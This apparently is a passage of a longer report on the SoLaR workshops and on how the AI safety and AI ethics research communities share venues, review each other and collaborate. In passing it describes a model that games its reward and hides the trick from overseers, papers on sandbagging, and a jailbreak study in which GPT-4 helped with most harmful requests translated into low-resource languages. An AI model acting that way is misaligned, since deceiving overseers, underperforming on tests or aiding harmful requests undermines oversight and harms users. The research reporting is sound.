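To a safety researcher, this is a model that gets its reward by a trick and hides the trick from its overseers, while to an ethics researcher it is a product that harms its most vulnerable users even though the average satisfaction score looks fine. It differs from the majority problem in the 2023 theorem about Borda counts because here the harmed users themselves give the approving feedback, so giving their ratings more weight would make the problem worse.

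### Fairer decisions from better examples

"On Demonstration Selection for Improving Fairness in Language Models", by Song Wang and colleagues, was a spotlight paper on a classic FATE subject. A demonstration is a worked example that a user puts in the prompt before the real question. For example, a bank might show a model eight past loan applications with their outcomes and then ask about a ninth. The model picks up the pattern without any change to its internal settings, so the choice of examples can affect its decisions. If all the rejected applicants in the examples are women, the model may treat that as part of the pattern. Choosing better examples is an attractive remedy because it needs no retraining or access to the model's inner workings, so even a customer can do it.

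The difficulty is in deciding what counts as fairer. One common measure, demographic parity, requires the same approval rate in every group:

P(approved | group A) = P(approved | group B).

Another, equal opportunity, requires the same approval rate among the people who would in fact repay:

P(approved | would repay, group A) = P(approved | would repay, group B).

Suppose each group has 100 applicants, of whom 60 in group A and 40 in group B would repay. A model that predicts repayment perfectly would approve exactly those applicants. It would satisfy equal opportunity but miss demographic parity by 20 percentage points. To approve 50 from each group, the bank would have to reject ten people in A who would repay and lend to ten in B who would not. An ethics researcher might add that the difference in repayment may come from past discrimination in wages or lending, in which case even a perfectly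 accurate model would perpetuate that injustice.

Selecting examples cannot determine which measure is right. Under the two-track system, technical reviewers can readily check whether a method narrows a given gap, but the people best prepared to ask whether that gap is the right one would mostly be reviewing for the other track.

### Sharing the benefits of AI between countries

Sam Manning, Claire Dennis and Stephen Clare presented "Ways Forward for Global AI Benefit Sharing" as a poster. It is about what happens if advanced AI creates great wealth that stays mostly in the few countries where the developers are. In a longer 2025 paper, "Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing", they and several colleagues distinguished between sharing the resources for building AI (such as computing power and data), sharing access to finished systems, and sharing the money that AI earns.

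Each option has a drawback. Computing power lets a country build systems for its own languages and needs, but it also gives more governments the means to build dangerous ones. Access to a finished system is easier to supervise, but the recipient depends on a foreign supplier that can raise the price or switch the service off. Money is the most flexible, but there has to be a profit and someone able to make its owners share it.

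Ethics researchers will recognize sharing the benefits of AI as a question of justice between rich and poor countries. Safety researchers also have reason to care, because a government that expects a share has more to gain from joining an international agreement on risk. These two reasons can conflict. Computing power may be the fairest thing to share because it gives the recipient the most independence, but someone worried about the spread of dangerous systems would object to sharing it for the same reason.

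### Montreal, October 2025

The third SoLaR workshop took place on 10 October 2025 in Montreal, at COLM, a conference first held the year before. The description on the SoLaR website returned to the 2023 wording and omitted the goal of dialogue between the safety and FATE communities. The website listed no organizers, so it is unclear whether the team had changed again.

The line-up changed before the workshop. An earlier list on SoLaR's *Speakers & Panelists* page had Lama Ahmad of OpenAI on outside assessments of AI systems, Mandy Wang of Princeton on language models in scientific research, and David Duvenaud of the University of Toronto on AI laboratories' plans and life after AGI. Of these three, only Duvenaud remained in October, with a new title for his talk. The other two speakers were Yulia Tsvetkov, whose subject was the safety and ethics of AI agents in health care, and Golnoosh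 Farnadi, who works on algorithmic fairness.

Duvenaud's new title was "Alignment is Not Enough: Anticipating Post-AGI Power-Seeking by Institutions and States". Earlier that year, in a paper on "gradual disempowerment", he, Krueger (one of SoLaR's founding organizers) and their colleagues had argued that people could lose control of their future without any AI system rebelling. Governments and companies serve people partly because they need them as workers, taxpayers and soldiers, and that need would shrink as AI took over the work. This argument comes from safety researchers, but it places much of the danger in institutions, as the reply to the 2023 pause letter did. It still concerns a future that many ethics researchers regard as a distraction.

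The workshop kept its two tracks, each with its own reviewers, but now described them in two different ways. SoLaR's *Submission Guide* (2025) kept the 2024 wording, which put quantitative work in the technical track. The home page renamed that track "ML" and moved empirical work outside the usual machine-learning methods, such as research with human participants, to the socio-technical track. An experiment on whether a chatbot changes voters' minds would be technical under the guide, because it is quantitative, but socio-technical under the home page, because its subjects are people. The home page also listed bias, crowdwork and the effects of deployment on society as ML topics, along with alignment and security, and put economic effects, risk assessment, regulation and philosophy in the socio-technical track.

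### A similar workshop, and the 2026 list

Seven weeks later, on 30 November 2025, a workshop with a similar name met at the Mexico City site of NeurIPS. ResponsibleFM (2025), short for Socially Responsible and Trustworthy Foundation Models, dealt with large general-purpose models of text and images. None of its fourteen organizers had organized SoLaR in 2023 or 2024, and they did not present the workshop as a successor. Some people took part in both, however. Choi was an adviser to ResponsibleFM, and Diyi Yang, who had opened the first SoLaR, gave a keynote.

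ResponsibleFM also brought the two subjects together. Yoshua Bengio spoke on the safety and social impact of the most advanced models, and Aylin Caliskan on fairness. The workshop description (NeurIPS, 2025) listed bias, misinformation, loss of privacy and environmental concerns among the harms, but not extinction or loss of control. The organizers welcomed papers from outside computer science but didn't announce a separate track for them. Papers could be nine pages long, and the organizers allowed four days between the submission deadline and the decisions, which left very little time for careful reading, especially by readers from another field. None of the nine papers chosen for talks was recognizably about law or philosophy, though one called for audits of hidden operations in commercial AI services.

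Neither workshop is on the preliminary list of 102 that NeurIPS accepted for December 2026. The list includes narrower workshops on related subjects, such as child safety, trustworthy evaluation, and the safety and security of AI agents. NeurIPS did not explain individual decisions, and the list does not show whether either team applied. SoLaR had already moved to COLM, so its absence from the list does not show that the series has ended.

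## Whether the two communities shared the venue

Two research communities can share a workshop by both appearing on the programme, by reviewing each other's work, or by producing work together. A public programme makes it fairly easy to check who appeared. The evidence on the other two is thinner, because reviewing is mostly confidential and collaborations seldom leave a record of how they began.

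### Appearing on the same programme

SoLaR's invited speakers came from both communities every year. The accepted papers are a better test, because there were many more of them and the organizers could choose only from what researchers submitted. The table below sorts the titles on the 2023 and 2024 NeurIPS programmes. A paper counts as about bias or representation if its main subject is bias, stereotypes, or the representation of particular groups, languages or cultures.

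| | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Papers listed | 60 | 71 |
| Mainly about bias or representation | 12 (20%) | 11 (15%) |
| All others | 48 | 60 |
| Spotlights about bias or representation | 2 of 16 | 1 of 6 |

These figures are an original count from the titles alone, and another reader's count might differ by a few papers. The count includes a system for translating Indonesian languages but leaves out the 2023 best paper on jailbreaks in low-resource languages, the 2024 spotlight on multilingual safety and a dataset of sensitive historical images. Adding those three would raise the share over both years from 18 to 20 per cent.

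The remaining 108 papers include work on privacy, invented facts, watermarks and legal liability, as well as AI safety. Ethics researchers would consider some of them part of their own field, such as the paper comparing training data to archives, so the count understates the presence of ethics research.

The ethics research that reached the workshop was mostly technical. Almost all of the 23 papers build or test a dataset, a measure or a training method. For example, Messi Lee, Calvin Lai and Jacob Montgomery had ChatGPT write about people of different backgrounds and found that its texts about African, Asian and Hispanic Americans were more alike than its texts about White Americans. An engineer can follow that experiment without any training in social theory. No title in either year is about the working conditions of people who label data, although SoLaR listed crowdwork among its topics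 in 2024.

### Reading and judging each other's work

SoLaR's calls for papers do not name the reviewers, so they do not show how often someone from one community reviewed a paper from the other. Such reviews could easily have happened in the technical track, which covered both bias and alignment, but were less likely between engineers and legal scholars.

Roytburg and Miller go further and ask for joint tracks and workshops that require technical and social scientists to write together, with mixed panels to review the results. They also complain that calls for papers still tend to put safety and ethics in separate tracks. That complaint only partly applies to SoLaR, because its tracks divided papers by method. To use mixed panels, however, SoLaR would have had to give up its separate reviewer pools.

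Safety and FATE researchers also spoke with each other in person at Stanford's Workshop on Sociotechnical AI Safety, where they discussed the safety community itself. According to the McCoy Family Center for Ethics in Society's *Toward a More Expansive Perspective on AI Safety*, Shazeda Ahmed opened by describing that community's close ties with effective altruism and related movements. Ahmed argued that this common outlook had helped the field grow and spread its ideas but risked excluding people who did not share it. Dylan Hadfield-Menell, who co-wrote SoLaR's poster on hidden context, then argued that if a system can exploit any flaw in the goal its designers wrote down, more people should take part in developing it. This used a standard safety argument to reach a conclusion that ethics researchers often defend. SoLaR's closest equivalent was its 2024 panel on AGI, which addressed a question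 that divides the communities but was not about either community.

### Four modes of engagement

The papers are another source of evidence, since a researcher who takes the other field seriously will usually mention it. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh looked for such mentions in 3,555 papers, about half from each field, and gave each paper two scores from 1 to 4.

The engagement score measures how directly a paper addresses the other field. A paper gets 1 if it never does, 2 if it cites the other field in passing, 3 if it discusses the field's positions and 4 if those positions are its central topic. The integration score measures how far a paper combines the two fields' concerns. A paper gets 1 if it stays within its own field or treats the other only as an opponent, 2 if it touches on topics from both, 3 if it argues that a problem belongs to both and 4 if it builds a framework or method to serve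 both.

Scores of 1 and 2 count as low and scores of 3 and 4 as high, which produces four modes:

| | Low integration | High integration |
|---|---|---|
| **Low engagement** | Disengagement: 3,373 papers | Compartmentalized coexistence: 72 papers |
| **High engagement** | Radical confrontation: 32 papers | Critical bridging: 59 papers |

Radical confrontation means trying to discredit the other side. Compartmentalized coexistence means sharing venues or topics without engaging with each other's arguments, for example by holding parallel conference tracks that don't interact. Critical bridging means working together on shared problems while acknowledging real disagreements. Disengagement accounts for 95.4 per cent of the papers. The table excludes 19 papers whose full text was not available online.

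There were too many papers to read closely in a reasonable time, so Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh used a language model, OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna, as a judge. They gave it the definitions and the text of each paper, and it returned the scores. The scale had four points, so the model could not default to a middle value when the right score was unclear.

They then scored 272 papers themselves, the 172 that the model had first put in the three rare modes and 100 chosen at random from the rest. They measured their agreement with the model using Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when two judges agree no more often than chance and 1 when they always agree. It was 0.48 for engagement and 0.38 for integration. Where the scores differed, they read the model's reasons and changed their own score if they were convinced, which raised the figures to 0.68 and 0.62. The later figures are therefore not a test of the model against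 independent human judgement.

The finding that most papers ignore the other field is reliable enough, but the number of bridging papers is less certain. If 2 per cent of the "disengaged" papers were really bridging papers, there would be 67 more of them, more than doubling the total. A random sample of 100 "disengaged" papers would still have a 13 per cent chance of containing none of these.

"Disengagement" is also a loaded term for what the scores measure. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh describe it as a deliberate refusal to engage, but a paper gets the same low scores if the other field isn't relevant to its subject. Someone studying how one component of a neural network adds numbers is not refusing to discuss discrimination. Much of the 95.4 per cent is probably ordinary specialization.

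The few papers that do engage differ by field. Ethics papers are over four times as likely as safety papers to be confrontational (1.48 per cent against 0.34). Safety papers are more likely to be bridging papers (2.14 per cent against 1.19) and about twice as likely to fall under coexistence. About 31 per cent of the bridging papers deal with moral reasoning, compared with 10 per cent of the disengaged ones. None of the bridging papers deals with resistance to deliberate attacks, the subject of a fifth of the disengaged papers.

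### Four SoLaR papers on the two scales

This table gives scores for four papers from the 2023 workshop to illustrate the scales. The scores are informal, based on comparing the papers with the published definitions, and do not come from Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh or their model.

| Paper | Engagement | Integration | Mode |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laine and colleagues on situational awareness | 1 | 1 | Disengagement |
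| Desai and colleagues on training data as an archive | 1 | 1 | Disengagement |
| Siththaranjan and colleagues on hidden context | 2 | 3 | Compartmentalized coexistence |
| Kirk and colleagues on "alignment" as an empty signifier | 3 | 3 | Critical bridging |

The situational-awareness and archive papers each stay within one field. The hidden-context paper gets a 3 for integration because it attributes both the neglect of minority preferences and vulnerability to jailbreaks to the same flaw in training. But it argues from voting theory and does not discuss ethics researchers' writing on alignment, so its engagement is low. Kirk and colleagues challenge how alignment researchers use their central term and offer a scheme that either field could adopt. A stricter reader might give their paper a 2 for engagement, on the grounds that it addresses dataset makers rather than AI safety as a field,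 which would move it to coexistence.

These papers were among the most relevant to the quarrel between the communities, so they cannot show what share of SoLaR's programme was bridging. They do show a weakness in the scales. The 2023 best paper, on jailbreaks in languages with little training data, would probably also fall under compartmentalized coexistence. GPT-4 gave usable help with 79 per cent of the harmful requests that Yong Zheng-Xin and colleagues translated into such languages. The paper directly connects an ethics problem with a safety problem, and it deals with deliberate attacks, a subject that no bridging paper in the larger study covered. It would score low on engagement only because it doesn't discuss the other field's positions.

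### Working together

SoLaR displayed at least one paper by people from both communities. "Towards Publicly Accountable Frontier LLMs", a 2023 poster, had ten authors, including Markus Anderljung, who works on the governance of advanced AI, and Rumman Chowdhury, who had led Twitter's team on machine-learning ethics. The paper sets out what outsiders need to examine a company's most advanced models, including access, independence and enough resources. Because outside examiners could look for discrimination or dangerous capabilities, the paper is useful to both communities. It was written before the workshop in New Orleans, so SoLaR gave it an audience but did not start the collaboration.

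The long survey of unsolved problems in alignment and safety led by Usman Anwar is a stronger candidate for work that grew out of the workshop. It appeared in April 2024, four months after the first SoLaR. Its authors include six organizers of one or both NeurIPS editions (Anwar, Krueger, Chan, Foerster, Choi and Saparov), as well as Korinek, who had spoken at the first, and Kasirzadeh. The timing does not show whether the workshop led to the survey or the survey led people to the workshop. Choi had also spoken at the first workshop, but Saparov joined the organizers only for the second, so the survey may have brought Saparov to SoLaR. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh also quote the survey as an example of a safety concern, so it is doubtful as a joint product of the two fields.

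Roytburg and Miller have much better data on collaboration in general. They started with 102,329 papers from twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025, and used keywords and then a language model to find the 6,442 that concern safety or ethics. They classed a paper as pure safety or pure ethics if all its keywords came from one list, and as mixed otherwise. Only 9.5 per cent were mixed. They classed authors similarly and drew a network linking co-authors, leaving out people with a single paper.

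In this network, 83.1 per cent of collaborations stay within one community. If authors chose partners without regard to field, the figure would be roughly half. But the 83.1 per cent figure seems to leave out the large group of authors who have published in both fields. Roytburg and Miller also report that 73.5 per cent of safety researchers' collaborations and 68.2 per cent of ethics researchers' collaborations are within their own community. For every 100 collaborations between the communities, those percentages imply about 277 within safety and 214 within ethics, and 491 out of 591 is 83.1 per cent. The three figures therefore agree exactly if the calculation covers only authors who have published in just one of the fields.

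Of the 4,564 authors in the network, 2,328 (51 per cent) have a mixed record. The 83.1 per cent therefore describes only how the specialists, who are a minority, choose their co-authors. A mixed record does not always mean that an author links the two communities, since a safety researcher can qualify as mixed by using one ethics keyword in one paper. The divide is real, but its size depends heavily on how the mixed authors are counted.

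Roytburg and Miller also measured how many steps of co-authorship separate safety researchers from ethics researchers. Two people who have written a paper together are one step apart, and someone who has written with only one of them is two steps from the other. Within five steps, 16.9 per cent of safety–ethics pairs are connected. When Roytburg and Miller kept the network the same but assigned the labels "safety" and "ethics" at random, the figure was 21.5 per cent. The difference is very unlikely to be due to chance, but it is moderate, and most pairs would not be connected within five steps even with random labels.

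They claim that contact between the fields depends on a handful of people. The best-connected 1 per cent of authors lie on 58.0 per cent of the shortest paths between safety and ethics researchers. When the safety and ethics labels are shuffled, the same authors still lie on 52.9 per cent. A few prolific people therefore connect most of this network however it is divided, and the division between safety and ethics adds only about five percentage points.

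Roytburg and Miller also compared the network with a randomly rewired version in which each author kept the same number of collaborators. The top 1 per cent carried only 38.3 per cent of the paths in the rewired version. So the real network depends unusually heavily on its busiest members, but that would be a problem for any two groups within it.

The claim that these bridges are fragile is weaker still. When Roytburg and Miller removed the 100 best-connected authors, the share of paths running through the top 1 per cent fell to zero. The same happened in both random versions, so the result is not evidence of anything special about safety and ethics.

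A workshop meant to connect the fields should therefore not rely on recruiting a few famous go-betweens. SoLaR's own effect on collaboration has not been measured because the data exclude workshops like it.

### The case against merging

Roytburg and Miller want safety and ethics to become a single discipline. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh are more cautious. They point out that "bridging" can mean connecting the communities, reconciling their moral and political outlooks, or working on shared problems, and they argue only for the last.

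They doubt that connecting the communities is feasible, because the two have different priorities and funding sources. It may not be desirable either. Two groups that start from different assumptions can pursue different lines of inquiry, and forcing a synthesis could dilute both. Confrontation can also be useful, because it can reveal whose evidence counts as authoritative and who decides what "real" safety research is. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh leave the question open because answering it would require fieldwork among researchers, and they studied only texts.

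The argument from diversity is persuasive where the two fields are learning different things, but weaker where they are separately learning the same thing, as they seem to be about testing AI systems. Among the 163 papers outside the disengaged group, about three-quarters from each field discuss what evidence a safety claim needs. Ethics researchers complain that many benchmarks lack a definition of what they measure. Safety researchers have found that a tool meant to detect whether a model treats a sentence as true may instead be detecting whether the sentence contains the word "not".

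SoLaR's programme had plenty of material for a joint discussion of testing. Florian Dorner and colleagues reported in 2023 that language models often agree both that they are introverted and that they are extraverted, so a personality test designed for people does not measure the same thing in a model. The 2024 papers on sandbagging gave another reason to distrust test results. Anyone designing a bias benchmark needs to know about both problems.

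Another shared problem is that safeguards can interfere with one another. Swanand Kadhe and colleagues studied this on a small scale in a 2023 poster, "FairSISA". A developer can train several smaller models on separate portions of the data and combine their answers, so that removing someone's data later requires retraining only the model that saw it. Kadhe and colleagues found that this arrangement can make the combined system less fair, and proposed corrections to its output. Their work required knowledge of both literatures, but not a merger of the two communities.

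The two pairs of researchers are closer in their practical proposals than in their stated aims. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh suggest exploring institutional arrangements such as joint doctoral programmes and shared standards for peer review. Roytburg and Miller's mixed review panels would be one way to develop such standards.

### A conference with the same aim

The International Association for Safe and Ethical AI (IASEAI) is trying to bring the two communities together on a larger scale. Purdue University's *The International Association for Safe and Ethical AI (IASEAI)* describes it as an independent nonprofit that connects experts from universities, policy groups, civil society and industry. It scheduled its first conference for 6 and 7 February 2025 at the OECD's headquarters in Paris. According to the Civic Tech Field Guide's *Conference of the International Association for Safe and Ethical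 AI (IASEAI)*, attendance was free but by invitation, and applicants had to submit a statement of interest or an abstract. Werner's *BABL AI to Contribute to AI Governance Workshop and Panel at IASEAI'26* (2026) lists the second conference for 24 to 26 February 2026 at UNESCO House in Paris.

IASEAI has its own conference, so it does not have to compete for space at another one. It also publishes formal proceedings, which AAAI Press prepares, whereas SoLaR stated in 2025 that all its papers would be non-archival. A paper in IASEAI's proceedings therefore brings career credit that a SoLaR paper does not. Roytburg and Miller published their study in those proceedings in July 2026.

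Formal publication is a drawback for a venue that wants to attract people from two fields. An ethics researcher who publishes at IASEAI normally gives up the chance to present the same paper at FAccT, whereas one who presented at SoLaR kept it. Roytburg and Miller also list IASEAI's call for papers among those that still put safety and ethics in separate tracks.
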